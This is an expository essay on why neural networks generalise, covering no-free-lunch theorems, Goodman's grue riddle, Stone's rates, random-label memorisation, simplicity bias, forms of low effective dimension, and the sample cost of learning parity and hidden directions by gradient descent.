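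*Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the same count to any task with *m* yes-or-no features. There are 2^*m* possible inputs, and a training set of size *n* fixes the outputs for *n* of them and leaves the rest unconstrained.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two values. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not. Tasting six kinds leaves four possible labellings, one for each combination of answers at the other two. Whatever a learning method predicts for those two kinds, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last, so its error on them, averaged over the four labellings,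 is one half.

### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 extends this result to learning methods in general. A learning method here is any rule that takes a training sample *S* and returns a function. The input space is finite or countable, the inputs may follow any distribution, and there are two possible labels. Then, in the form that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give,

average over *g* and *S* of (error on inputs outside *S*) = 1/2

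The average over *g* gives equal weight to every way of labelling the inputs. In the full version, labels can be partly random, and the average gives equal weight to every probability of a "yes" between 0 and 1, separately for each input. On this average, picking the function with the fewest training errors does no better on unseen inputs than picking the one with the most.

The theorem counts errors only on inputs that were absent from training. This restriction often makes little difference. For example, with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples, excluding the training inputs changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

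This is consistent with the guarantee that a random test sample provides, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible *g*. It makes assumptions about how the tester drew the inputs but none about the right answers. If the answers at 18,400 different unseen positions were coin tosses, a finished network would get about half of them wrong, and its chance of a perfect score would be 2^-18,400. A perfect score is therefore overwhelming evidence that the answers are not coin tosses. Someone who insisted on weighting all functions equally would have to attribute the score to luck and still give even odds at the next untested position.

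Random sampling therefore supplies the assumption that premise 2 requires, but only for the average error. All we learn about one particular untested position is that it belongs to a population in which errors are rare.

A weaker theorem does not require the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a version from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. If the training sample covers at most half of the inputs, then for every learning method there is some task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, even though another method solves it perfectly. So no method that works from data alone succeeds on every task that some method can learn.

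### Hume, Goodman and the choice of features

Philosophers call this the problem of induction. David Hume argued in 1739 that even after seeing two things together many times, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about cases outside our experience. As later philosophers reconstruct his argument, neither logic alone nor experience can justify such an inference. Logic does not rule out the pattern breaking tomorrow, and arguing from experience that patterns will continue because they have continued in the past already relies on induction.

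Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the logical half of Hume's argument. For any learning method there is a possible world in which it fails, so logic alone can't prove that it will succeed. They also discuss an objection by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A chess program may rely on facts about chess, and a cat detector on facts about light and fur. These narrower assumptions also need support, but people can examine them one at a time.

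Nelson Goodman's riddle, published in 1954, shows why assuming that nature is uniform would not help much. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. Each continues an observed pattern, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. The evidence favours the first only if "green" is a better predicate than "grue" for making predictions, and examining the emeralds cannot establish that.

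Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words you start with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". *Limitations* has a version of this with three yes-or-no features *x*, *y* and *z*. Let *a* be true when an odd number of *x*, *y* and *z* are true, *b* when exactly one of *x* and *y* is, and *c* when exactly one of *y* and *z* is. The new features carry the same information as the old ones, but the rule "*a* is true" is trivial in the new features and needs a large decision tree in the old ones. The old features look just as contrived when defined in terms of the new ones, since *y* is true exactly when an odd number of *a*, *b* and *c* are true.

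Features in machine learning play the role of Goodman's predicates. Suppose every training position has at most two queens a side. One rule adds nine pawns to the evaluation for each queen, while another does so only for the first two queens and adds nothing for additional ones. Both rules fit the data perfectly, and no number of positions with two queens or fewer a side can favour either. A programmer who counts queens would find the second rule more complicated because it has an exception. But if a network has a hidden unit whose output stops rising at two queens, the second rule is simpler because it only multiplies that output by nine, whereas the first needs another unit for the additional queens. Premise 2 therefore leads to premise 4, because a network that learns its own features also learns which continuation of the data counts as simple.

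### Why smoothness is not enough

The mildest assumption people usually add is smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs have similar answers, but it is too weak in many dimensions. Bellman wrote of the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s to describe the difficulty of tabulating functions of many variables on a grid. Ten divisions on one axis give ten cells. Ten on each of 40 axes give 10^40 cells, the usual figure for the number of chess positions, which is far too many to measure a value for each.

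Larger cells don't solve the problem, because they stop being local. In a 40-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with 1% of the volume has sides 89% as long as the original's (0.01^(1/40) ≈ 0.89). A method that averages the nearest 1% of evenly spread examples therefore averages over nearly the full range of every coordinate.

The statistician Charles Stone worked out the exact cost in 1982. Suppose the labels contain some random noise and the true function has *s* derivatives of bounded size in *d* dimensions. As the number of examples *n* grows, the best squared error that any method can guarantee for all such functions shrinks in proportion to

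*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s* + *d*))

Stone's rate can be roughly derived from a method that averages the examples in cells of width *h*. Smoothness limits the error from variation within a cell to about *h*^*s*, or *h*^(2*s*) when squared. Each cell holds about *nh*^*d* examples, so averaging leaves a squared error from noise of about 1/(*nh*^*d*). Narrower cells reduce the first error but increase the second. The best width makes the two squared errors equal, which gives *h* = *n*^(−1/(2*s* + *d*)). Substituting this width into either one gives Stone's rate.

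Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^((2*s* + *d*)/(2*s*)) times as much data.

| Derivatives *s* | Dimensions *d* | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 10 | 64 times |
| 1 | 40 | 2^21, or about 2.1 million times |
| 20 | 40 | 4 times |
| 1 | 3,072 | about 5 × 10^462 times |

The problem stays hard even without noise. Exact labels, such as a chess engine's scores, would lower the factor for one derivative and 40 dimensions only from 2^21 to 2^20. Assuming twenty derivatives in 40 dimensions would make the problem easy, but that is a very strong assumption. Chess in its plain encoding does not satisfy even the weaker assumption of one derivative, as the example of the queen on f3 and g3 showed.

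The last row of the table is the size of a picture in CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. Networks learn to classify these pictures well from 50,000 examples. They could not do this if they could rely only on one derivative of smoothness in 3,072 dimensions. The task must have more structure, for instance because the answer depends on far fewer coordinates, and the networks must somehow exploit it.

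### Networks that fit random labels

For a long time, the standard explanation of why a learning method works was that it can express only a limited set of functions. If a method chooses from a finite set *F* of functions and picks the one with the fewest errors on *n* training examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best function in *F* by at most √(ln|*F*|/(2*n*)). With a million functions and 18,400 examples, this bound is 1.9 percentage points. More general versions replace ln|*F*| with a measure of the set's capacity, roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels.

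*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this explanation could apply to neural networks. The researchers replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained standard networks on them with the usual settings. The random labels had no pattern to learn, so a network of limited capacity should have failed to fit them. The table shows the accuracy of three networks trained without any of the usual methods for discouraging overfitting.

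| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks had memorised the random labels, and training took only slightly longer than on the true ones. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without any tuning for the task. Memorising doesn't require a large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels on *n* examples with *d* coordinates. For CIFAR-10,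 that is about 100,000 weights.

If a network can fit practically any of the 10^50,000 labellings of the training pictures, the bound above comes to √(50,000 × ln 10 / 100,000), or 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is worthless. Counting only the labellings that training can reach wouldn't help, because the network fit the random labels through training.

Capacity therefore cannot explain why the small Inception network reached 86% accuracy on new pictures after training on true labels, because the same network, trained in the same way on the same pictures, failed completely when the labels were random. The usual methods of discouraging overfitting also explain little of this success, since the best combination of them raised the network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.31%.

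The column for true test labels bears on premise 2. All three networks reproduced the same 50,000 training labels without error, but their accuracy on new pictures ranged from 52% to 86%. The training labels therefore gave no basis for choosing between them. The difference came from the inductive bias of each design. The bias of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, happened to suit photographs better.

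*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on images with random labels, then on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves, and sometimes hurt it, because the later layers had become too specialised.

### Is the uniform average a fair starting point?

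Many researchers reject Wolpert's theorem as a guide to practice because it averages over all labellings with equal weight. That weighting is itself an assumption, and it rules out learning in advance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who call this weighting the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. It is no surprise that all methods do equally badly in such a universe.

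Wolpert argued that anyone who relies on a method must first show that it suits the world, not that all methods are equally good in practice. He pointed out that one could just as well assume unequal weights that favour a rival method, and that as many sets of weights favour one method as the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the equal weighting one level up, and that Wolpert must defend it. They are right that he must, but premise 2 requires only the even split among functions that fit the sample, which remains without the equal weights.

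Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real tasks are nothing like a random draw. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. At most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so random labels are nearly always incompressible. The team used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and several tabular datasets, and could therefore reject the hypothesis that those labels were random with extremely high confidence.

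They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which makes the connection exact. On *n* randomly labelled examples, a classifier that takes *K* bits to describe can beat guessing by only about *K*/*n* bits per example. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, each label contains 3.3 bits, of which a 1,000-bit classifier could save about 0.02. If a classifier does much better, the labels have structure.

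Chess is extremely simple by this measure. The rules, together with the recursion that defines the value of a position, fit into a program of a few kilobytes, whereas a typical function on 10^40 positions needs about 10^40 bits. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and nobody can run that program to the end. Goldblum and colleagues note that standard networks spend a bounded amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short programs. A chess network therefore has to approximate the true function with a different one, and we cannot infer from the short rules how simple the best approximation is.

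### Guarantees relative to a model

In their second reply, Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that every method needs a bias. They point out that many standard methods take both the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate functions that the user chooses for the task. A method that picks the candidate with the fewest training errors is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best in the set, while one that picks the candidate with the most errors is guaranteed to do nearly as badly as the worst. Anyone who has chosen a set of candidates therefore has a reason to prefer the first method.

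These guarantees also hold under Wolpert's average, but with enough data, the best and worst candidates in any set of modest size then both have error rates close to one half, so it makes little difference which one a method picks.

This reply answers the charge that all learning methods are equally unjustified, but it gives less support to a claim about a particular network. The guarantee compares the result with the best candidate in the chosen model, and that candidate may be poor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, which may rest on further assumptions that need justifying in turn, leading back to Hume's problem of induction.

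Deep learning fits the scheme badly in any case. A large network can express nearly every function, so we can infer little from that set of functions about what the user believes. Many of these functions fit the training data perfectly, and the bias lies in which one training finds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the method and the model are hard to separate here.

### The preference for simple functions

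The most popular account of that hidden bias is that networks tend towards simple functions. In his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studied this by setting a network's weights at random and recording which function resulted. On yes-or-no inputs, the probability of getting a function *f* was at most about 2^(−*aK*(*f*)), where *K*(*f*) is a measure of the function's complexity. With *a* = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower this upper bound by a factor of about a thousand.

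Mingard also weakened the bias by giving the initial weights a wider spread, which pushes *a* below 1. These networks generalise poorly because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. When *a* is 1, the falling probability of each function cancels that growth. When *a* is smaller, the probability falls too slowly to cancel it, so complex functions get most of the total probability. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the bias changed how well the networks generalised.

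Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to them. This probability fell roughly exponentially as the formulas grew longer. Even GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would predict. The researchers also arranged tables of data, such as airline delays, as images and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well, although the tables had no spatial structure for the filters to exploit.

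Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. Zhang and colleagues suggested that stochastic gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the architecture, since networks also generalise well under other training procedures. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* similarly argues that simple functions correspond to exponentially more settings of the weights than complex ones, and that training is close to picking at random among the settings that fit the data.

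Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the usual account of generalisation does not explain why preferring simple functions leads to right answers. They quote Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 claim that a flexible set of functions, a demand to fit the data and a bias towards simplicity are enough to reproduce what networks do. They reply that classical theory has theorems that give guarantees for simple sets of functions, but they know of no comparable guarantee for a single simple function. Which functions are simple also depends on the language used to describe them, as with "grue".

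There is a bound that looks like a counterexample, and Goldblum and colleagues rely on it. If a function has a description of *K* bits in a language fixed beforehand, then with probability 1 − *δ* its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*n*))

If a function can be described in 1,000 bits and fits 50,000 examples perfectly, its error rate is below 8.4% with 99% confidence. A function that has memorised 50,000 random ten-class labels needs about 166,000 bits, which again gives a bound of 107%, and this is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The formula therefore separates the two cases in the random-label experiment, which capacity could not do.

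Sterkenburg and colleagues correctly object that bounds of this type are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is a fact about the task. Once somebody has found a short description that fits, though, the bound holds without any further assumption about the task. It works because few functions can have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck. The same guarantee would hold for grue-like functions in a language that gave them short descriptions, so the bound gives no special reason to prefer functions that are simple in the ordinary sense. Ordinary simplicity helps only because, in the tasks people have tried, functions with short descriptions in ordinary languages do fit the data.

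Why they fit is an open question. The textbook infers that the world can't be random because we can learn. Our ability to learn is reasonable evidence for this, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the inference can't also explain why we can learn, since it starts from that success. They also consider the possibility that people make data simple when they collect and sort it. The new ImageNet test sets showed how much choices about collecting and sorting data can affect a score.

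Spelda and Stritecky, in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, conclude that simplicity cannot serve as a universal principle, because confirming it would require facts from domains that nobody has examined. They instead look for support in local facts about each task. Evidence that a network has a good bias for animal photographs therefore gives limited support in chess, and evidence from club chess games gives limited support in very different positions.

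### What the bias leaves open at a given position

Suppose a simplicity bias has led a network to a short rule that fits every labelled chess position. The rule could still be wrong at a particular unlabelled position. A rival rule that gives the opposite answer there and agrees everywhere else fits the labels equally well, and describing it takes about 133 more bits, enough to name the position. With 50,000 examples and a 1,000-bit rule, this raises the bound on the error rate only from 8.4% to 8.9%. The bound limits the average error, so it does almost nothing to rule out a single exception.

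The bias itself distinguishes more sharply between the rival and the original rule. If each extra bit halves a function's weight, the rival gets about 2^-133 of the rule's weight, so an exception at that position is very improbable. This conclusion is only as reliable as the weights. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes the same complaint about theorems that guarantee good results relative to a learner's own prior. We learn little from them unless that prior matches the problems the learner will face.

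Even if the weights are right, they do not support a worst-case guarantee. An exception could occur at any of about 2^133 positions. The rules with exactly one exception have about the same combined weight as the rule with none, apart from the few bits needed to write "except". No feasible sample would eliminate more than a tiny share of these one-exception rules.

Exceptions that follow a pattern are a more practical worry because they can be described much more briefly. "Except when a side has more than two queens" takes far fewer than 133 bits and changes the answer at an enormous number of positions. It takes no extra bits in a network whose hidden unit stops rising at two queens. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong rule, and the network would still score very well on club games, where a third queen is rare. Choosing between the two rules requires labelled positions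 where a side has three queens, or prior knowledge of how queens should be counted.

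## Forms of the low-dimension assumption and how each reduces the data needed

Premise 3, that the right answer depends on far fewer coordinates than the input has, could help explain why networks learn from far less data than Stone's rate for smooth functions implies they need. But researchers use "low effective dimension" for at least five different claims about the inputs or the answers, and these claims reduce the data needed by different amounts.

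### Inputs near a surface

The manifold hypothesis holds that the inputs lie near an *m*-dimensional manifold inside the *d*-dimensional input space. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension, so a curve is a manifold with *m* = 1. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives the example of pictures of one object under different lighting and from different camera positions. A few numbers specify the lighting and the camera position, however many pixels each picture has.

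The number *m* is the intrinsic dimension. If the answer also varies smoothly along the surface, *m* replaces *d* in Stone's rate, because it takes only about *h*^(−*m*) cells of width *h* to cover the surface, against *h*^(−*d*) for the whole space. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to

*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s* + *m*))

With *m* = 4 and one derivative, halving the squared error takes 2^(6/2), or 8, times as much data, regardless of the number of pixels.

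A hypothesis about "some smooth surface" needs a limit on how crumpled the surface may be, since a long enough curve can pass close to every point of a cube. Fefferman and colleagues limit its volume *V* and its reach *τ*, which is the largest distance within which every point off the surface has a single nearest point on it. A tight fold or two sheets that nearly touch make the reach small. They then ask how many random inputs it takes to tell whether some such surface passes within a mean squared distance *ε* of the data. Apart from a term for the confidence level and constants that depend only on *m*, the answer is

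*N* ln⁴(*N*/*ε*)/*ε*², where *N* = *V*(1/*τ*^*m* + 1/(*ετ*)^(*m*/2))

The ambient dimension *d* does not appear in the formula and may even be infinite. However, the guarantee is far from a practical test. For a two-dimensional surface with *V* = 1, *τ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.01, the formula gives about 2 × 10^11 inputs if the constants are 1. The number of arithmetic steps grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

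Even if the hypothesis holds, better coverage of the surface does not determine the function away from it. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, considers data that all lie on a lower-dimensional slice of the input space, and notes that the function can be continued off the slice in infinitely many ways. In one of his examples, the data trace the curve cos(√(*x*² + 400)) along a line. One way to extend it to a plane is to repeat the same curve at every value of the new coordinate *y*. Another is the circular ripple cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)), which gives the same curve where *y* = 20. Ord prefers the ripple because its formula is simpler than that of the slice, but both extensions fit the data equally well.

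A chess network can have the same problem. Suppose no training position has the black king on a1. In the plain 768-entry encoding, the entry for that king and square is then zero throughout training. Each correction to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to this entry never receive one. Unless the training method also shrinks all weights, these weights keep their random starting values, which the network will use the first time a black king reaches a1.

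### Answers that depend on few directions or few variables

The other main version of premise 3 concerns the answers and lets the inputs fill the whole space. In a multi-index model, the answer depends on *x* only through a few weighted sums of its coordinates:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*Wx*)

Here *W* is a matrix with *r* rows, one for each weighted sum, and *g* is any function of *r* numbers. Each row is a direction in the input space. When *r* = 1, the model is called a single-index model. For example, whether a picture's average brightness exceeds some level depends on one direction, in which every pixel has the same weight.

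Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, estimate that finding the *r* directions to within an error *ε* takes on the order of *dr*/*ε*² examples, given unlimited computing time. The method lists closely spaced sets of *r* directions that cover all the possibilities, then picks the set that fits the data best. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to *d*, because describing the directions takes about *dr* numbers. Once the directions are known, learning *g* is a problem in *r* dimensions, so *r* replaces *d* in Stone's rate.

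A stronger assumption is sparsity, where the answer depends on only *k* of the *d* variables. A sparse function is a multi-index model whose directions line up with the coordinate axes. Average brightness is not sparse, since it uses every pixel. Sparsity makes the search easier because there are only finitely many sets of variables to choose from. For a single direction concentrated on *s* variables, Bruna and Hsu report that the number of examples grows in proportion to *s* log(2*d*/*s*). With ten relevant variables among 10,000, that expression is about 76, whereas a method that ignores sparsity needs a number of examples proportional to *d*, which is 10,000 here.

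The manifold hypothesis and the multi-index model are independent, and each can hold where the other doesn't help. For example, a curve could wind through all 3,072 dimensions of the space of CIFAR-10 pictures and be divided into ten million short arcs, each labelled by a coin toss. The inputs would have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but 50,000 examples would reveal the labels of at most 0.5% of the arcs, and any method could only guess the rest. Projecting the curve onto a few directions would not help, because even if the arcs stayed separate, their labels would still be random.

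In another example, all 3,072 coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the label is +1 if their sum is positive and −1 otherwise. The inputs fill the space instead of lying on a thin surface, but the label depends on only one direction. Averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label, estimates that direction. With 307,200 examples, a hundred for each coordinate, the estimate is typically about 7 degrees off, and a rule that uses it mislabels 7 in every 180 new inputs, or 4%. By a rough calculation, copying the label of the nearest of those examples would be right only about 52% of the time, because the distance between two inputs depends almost entirely on the 3,071 directions that don't affect the label.

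### Functions built from small functions

The two spheres that Gilmer and colleagues used satisfy none of these assumptions in a useful way. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, and the distance from the centre depends equally on every direction. Yet a simple rule separates the spheres by comparing the sum of the squared coordinates with a threshold. No step in this calculation needs more than two inputs, because a computer adds numbers two at a time.

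Tomaso Poggio calls this property sparse compositionality. A function has it if it can be written as a composition of functions that each take few inputs. With four variables, for example,

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) = *h*₁(*h*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), *h*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄))

Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed in 2020 that when the target function is a composition of simpler functions, a suitable deep network can learn it at the rate of its hardest component, apart from logarithmic factors. If every component has one derivative and at most *t* inputs, the squared error shrinks as *n*^(−2/(2 + *t*)), where *n* is the number of training examples. With two inputs per component, halving the error takes 4 times as much data, however many variables the whole function has. The theorem applies to a network that fits the training data nearly as well as any network in a chosen set, but it does not show that gradient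 descent will find one.

This may be the most widely applicable of the five assumptions, because every function that a computer can evaluate quickly seems to satisfy it. In *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, a draft he credits to himself "with Gemini (and ChatGPT)", Poggio (2026) argues that efficient computability logically implies sparse compositionality. For yes-or-no inputs, this is because a digital computer combines a few bits at a time, so a short computation is already a composition of small functions. Stockfish's score for a chess position is therefore compositional, but the argument does not apply to the position's true value, because nobody has a fast program for computing it.

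An assumption this broad can explain only part of why learning works. Ciphers are also quick to compute, but their designers choose the small steps so that nobody can work out the key from examples. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on what networks can represent, describes real-world functions as solvable piece by piece and step by step. For example, anyone who can add two numbers can add a long list. The essay also cites functions that deep networks can express efficiently but do not learn in practice.

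### A few large eigenvalues

The fifth version of premise 3 comes from kernel regression. A kernel is a formula, chosen in advance, that scores the similarity of any two inputs. The method predicts the answer for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and a penalty *λ* keeps the function from bending too sharply to fit noise. Mathematically, the kernel splits every function it can produce into independent components, each with an eigenvalue *μ*ⱼ that measures how readily the method fits that component. The effective dimension is

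*d*_eff(*λ*) = Σⱼ *μ*ⱼ/(*μ*ⱼ + *λ*)

A component with an eigenvalue far above *λ* adds almost 1 to the effective dimension, and one with an eigenvalue far below *λ* adds almost nothing. Suppose there are 3,072 components, ten with an eigenvalue of 1 and the rest with 0.00001, and *λ* is 0.01. The ten large ones add 9.9 in total and the other 3,062 add 3.1, so the effective dimension is 13. If the labels contain noise with variance *σ*², the noise adds at most about *σ*²*d*_eff/*n* to the squared error, as if the problem had 13 unknowns instead of 3,072.

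The method recovers only a share *μ*ⱼ/(*μ*ⱼ + *λ*) of each component, which is 99% for the ten large ones and 0.1% for the others. It therefore almost completely misses any part of the right answer that lies in the others. A low effective dimension helps only if the right answer lies mostly in the components that the kernel favours. *d*_eff cannot show whether this is the case, because its formula does not depend on the answer.

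Kernels usually have infinitely many eigenvalues that fall off gradually. If *μ*ⱼ = 1/*j*², the effective dimension is about 1.57/√*λ*. For a target that suits the kernel, the error from the penalty is roughly proportional to *λ* and the error from noise to 1/(*n*√*λ*). Choosing *λ* to balance the two gives a squared error proportional to *n*^(−2/3).

The table compares the five assumptions. The first four rows assume one derivative, and the examples use small numbers chosen for illustration.

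| Assumption | What determines the rate | Example | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs near a surface | Intrinsic dimension *m* | *m* = 4 | 8 times as much |
| Answer depends on few directions | Number of directions *r*, once found | *r* = 2 | 4 times |
| Answer depends on few variables | Number of variables *k*, once found | *k* = 3 | 5.7 times |
| Composition of small functions | Most inputs to any component, *t* | *t* = 2 | 4 times |
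| Few large eigenvalues | How fast the eigenvalues fall | *μ*ⱼ = 1/*j*² | 2.8 times |

### A short description that is hard to find

Finding the low-dimensional structure can be most of the difficulty, and the words "once found" in the table leave that step out. Parity is a standard example. Suppose each input is 133 random bits, enough to give each of 10^40 chess positions its own number, and the label records whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The learner knows that three bits matter but not which three.

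There are 133 × 132 × 131/6 = 383,306 possible sets of three bits. Any wrong set agrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 26 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is 383,305/2^26, or about 0.006. A computer can quickly check every set against 26 examples. Gaussian elimination can find the right set without checking them all, because parity is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. This method needs about 140 examples, and their labels must contain no errors.

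Parity is much harder to learn by gradient descent, which improves a network by following correlations, because parity has almost none. Knowing one or two of the three bits leaves the label as uncertain as before, so predicting it requires all three.

A rough calculation shows how many examples training needs. A hidden unit typically starts with random weights of size about 1/√*d* on each of its *d* inputs. The training signal for the weight on one relevant bit is proportional to the product of the weights on the other two, which is about 1/*d*, or 0.0075 for 133 bits. With *n* examples, chance correlations add noise of about 1/√*n* to that signal, so it stands out only when *n* exceeds about *d*², or 17,689. That is some 700 times as many examples as the problem requires in principle, and the estimate leaves out constant factors.

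The gap widens quickly with the number of relevant bits. For a parity of ten bits out of 133, there are about 3 × 10^14 candidate sets, and 56 examples are still enough to identify the right one. The same calculation for gradient descent gives 133^9, or about 10^19 examples.

This example supports both sides of the argument about testing. For three bits, a network that finds the rule is right on every input, even though 17,689 examples are a negligible share of the input space. Low effective dimension can therefore make it possible for even a plain network to learn from a tiny sample. For ten bits, the assumption is just as true, but in practice the network would memorise its examples and guess on new ones. A score near 50% on a random test would reveal this failure at once.

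### When gradient descent finds the directions

Parity is an extreme case. Since about 2021, theorists have worked out which other functions are hard in the same way. Most of their results assume Gaussian inputs, with each coordinate drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

The simplest case is a single hidden direction *u*, with *y* = *g*(*u*·*x*). A unit starts with a random direction whose overlap with *u* (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 1/√*d*, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. Training has to increase this overlap to nearly 1, and how fast it can do so depends on the shape of *g*.

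Theorists describe the shape of *g* with Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins *z*, *z*² − 1, *z*³ − 3*z*. No two are correlated when *z* is normally distributed. The information exponent *l* is the degree of the first one that correlates with *g*(*z*). It is 1 for any increasing function, 2 for *z*² and 3 for *z*³ − 3*z*. Bruna and Hsu explain that the pull towards the right direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power *l* − 1. In 1,000 dimensions the overlap starts at about 0.03, so the relative pull at the start is about 1 for *l* = 1, 0.03 for *l* = 2 and 0.001 for *l* = 3.

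In 2021, Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved that stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, needs on the order of *d* examples when *l* = 1, *d* log *d* when *l* = 2 and *d*^(*l* − 1) when *l* is 3 or more. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 examples for *l* = 1, about 7,000 for *l* = 2, a million for *l* = 3 and a billion for *l* = 4. The algorithm uses nearly all of them while the unit has barely begun to turn towards *u*.

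In 2022, Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi showed that when there are several hidden directions, the first gradient step on a two-layer network already points along directions in which *g* curves on average. If these cover all the hidden directions, about *d*² examples are enough. A kernel method whose similarity score treats all directions alike needs about *d*^*p* examples to learn a polynomial of degree *p*. For a polynomial of degree 4 in 1,000 dimensions, the network therefore needs on the order of a million examples and the kernel method 10^12. The difference arises because a kernel method works in a fixed representation that a person has chosen, while the network can change its own (*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, 2026).

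With several directions, the order in which a network finds them matters too. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz compared functions of bits written as +1 and −1. The parity of three bits is the product *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃, and a network must discover all three bits together. The function *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ contains the same product but is far easier to learn. Its first term correlates with bit 1 alone, so the network can find that bit first. The second term then reveals bit 2, and the third reveals bit 3. Abbe and his colleagues call such a function a staircase. The leap is the largest number of new bits that the network must find at one step, which is 3 for the parity and 1 for the staircase. Bruna and Hsu report that, for a class of such functions, the number of examples needed grows as *d*^(*l* − 1), where *l* is now the leap, so with a leap of 3 it grows as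 *d*².

The staircase has a longer formula than the parity but is easier to learn. So although Mingard and others found that networks are biased toward short descriptions, training may not reach the shortest rule that fits the data.

Part of the difficulty comes from the training method rather than the task. For example, *y* = *z*³ − 3*z* has an information exponent of 3, but if the learner squares the labels first, *y*² correlates with *z*² − 1 and the exponent drops to 2. Bruna and Hsu describe how networks can get a similar benefit without transforming the labels. When training uses the same example twice, the first step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the label, and the second step then responds non-linearly to the label. Ben Arous and colleagues' million examples for *l* = 3 are thus needed because each example is used only once.

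The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended it to several directions and proved that, for an exponent *k* above 2, about *d*^(*k*/2) examples are enough for an efficient algorithm, and that no algorithm in a broad class can succeed with fewer. For polynomials, regions bounded by a few flat planes, and the outputs of fixed networks with few input directions, *k* is at most 2, so the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to *d*.

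Parity remains hard because its labels take only two values, so transforming them can at most rename them. For the Gaussian version, where the label is the sign of a product of *r* hidden coordinates, Damian and colleagues find an exponent of *r*. Ten hidden coordinates in *d* = 1,000 dimensions would require on the order of 10^15 examples, although a brute-force search would need only a number proportional to *d*.

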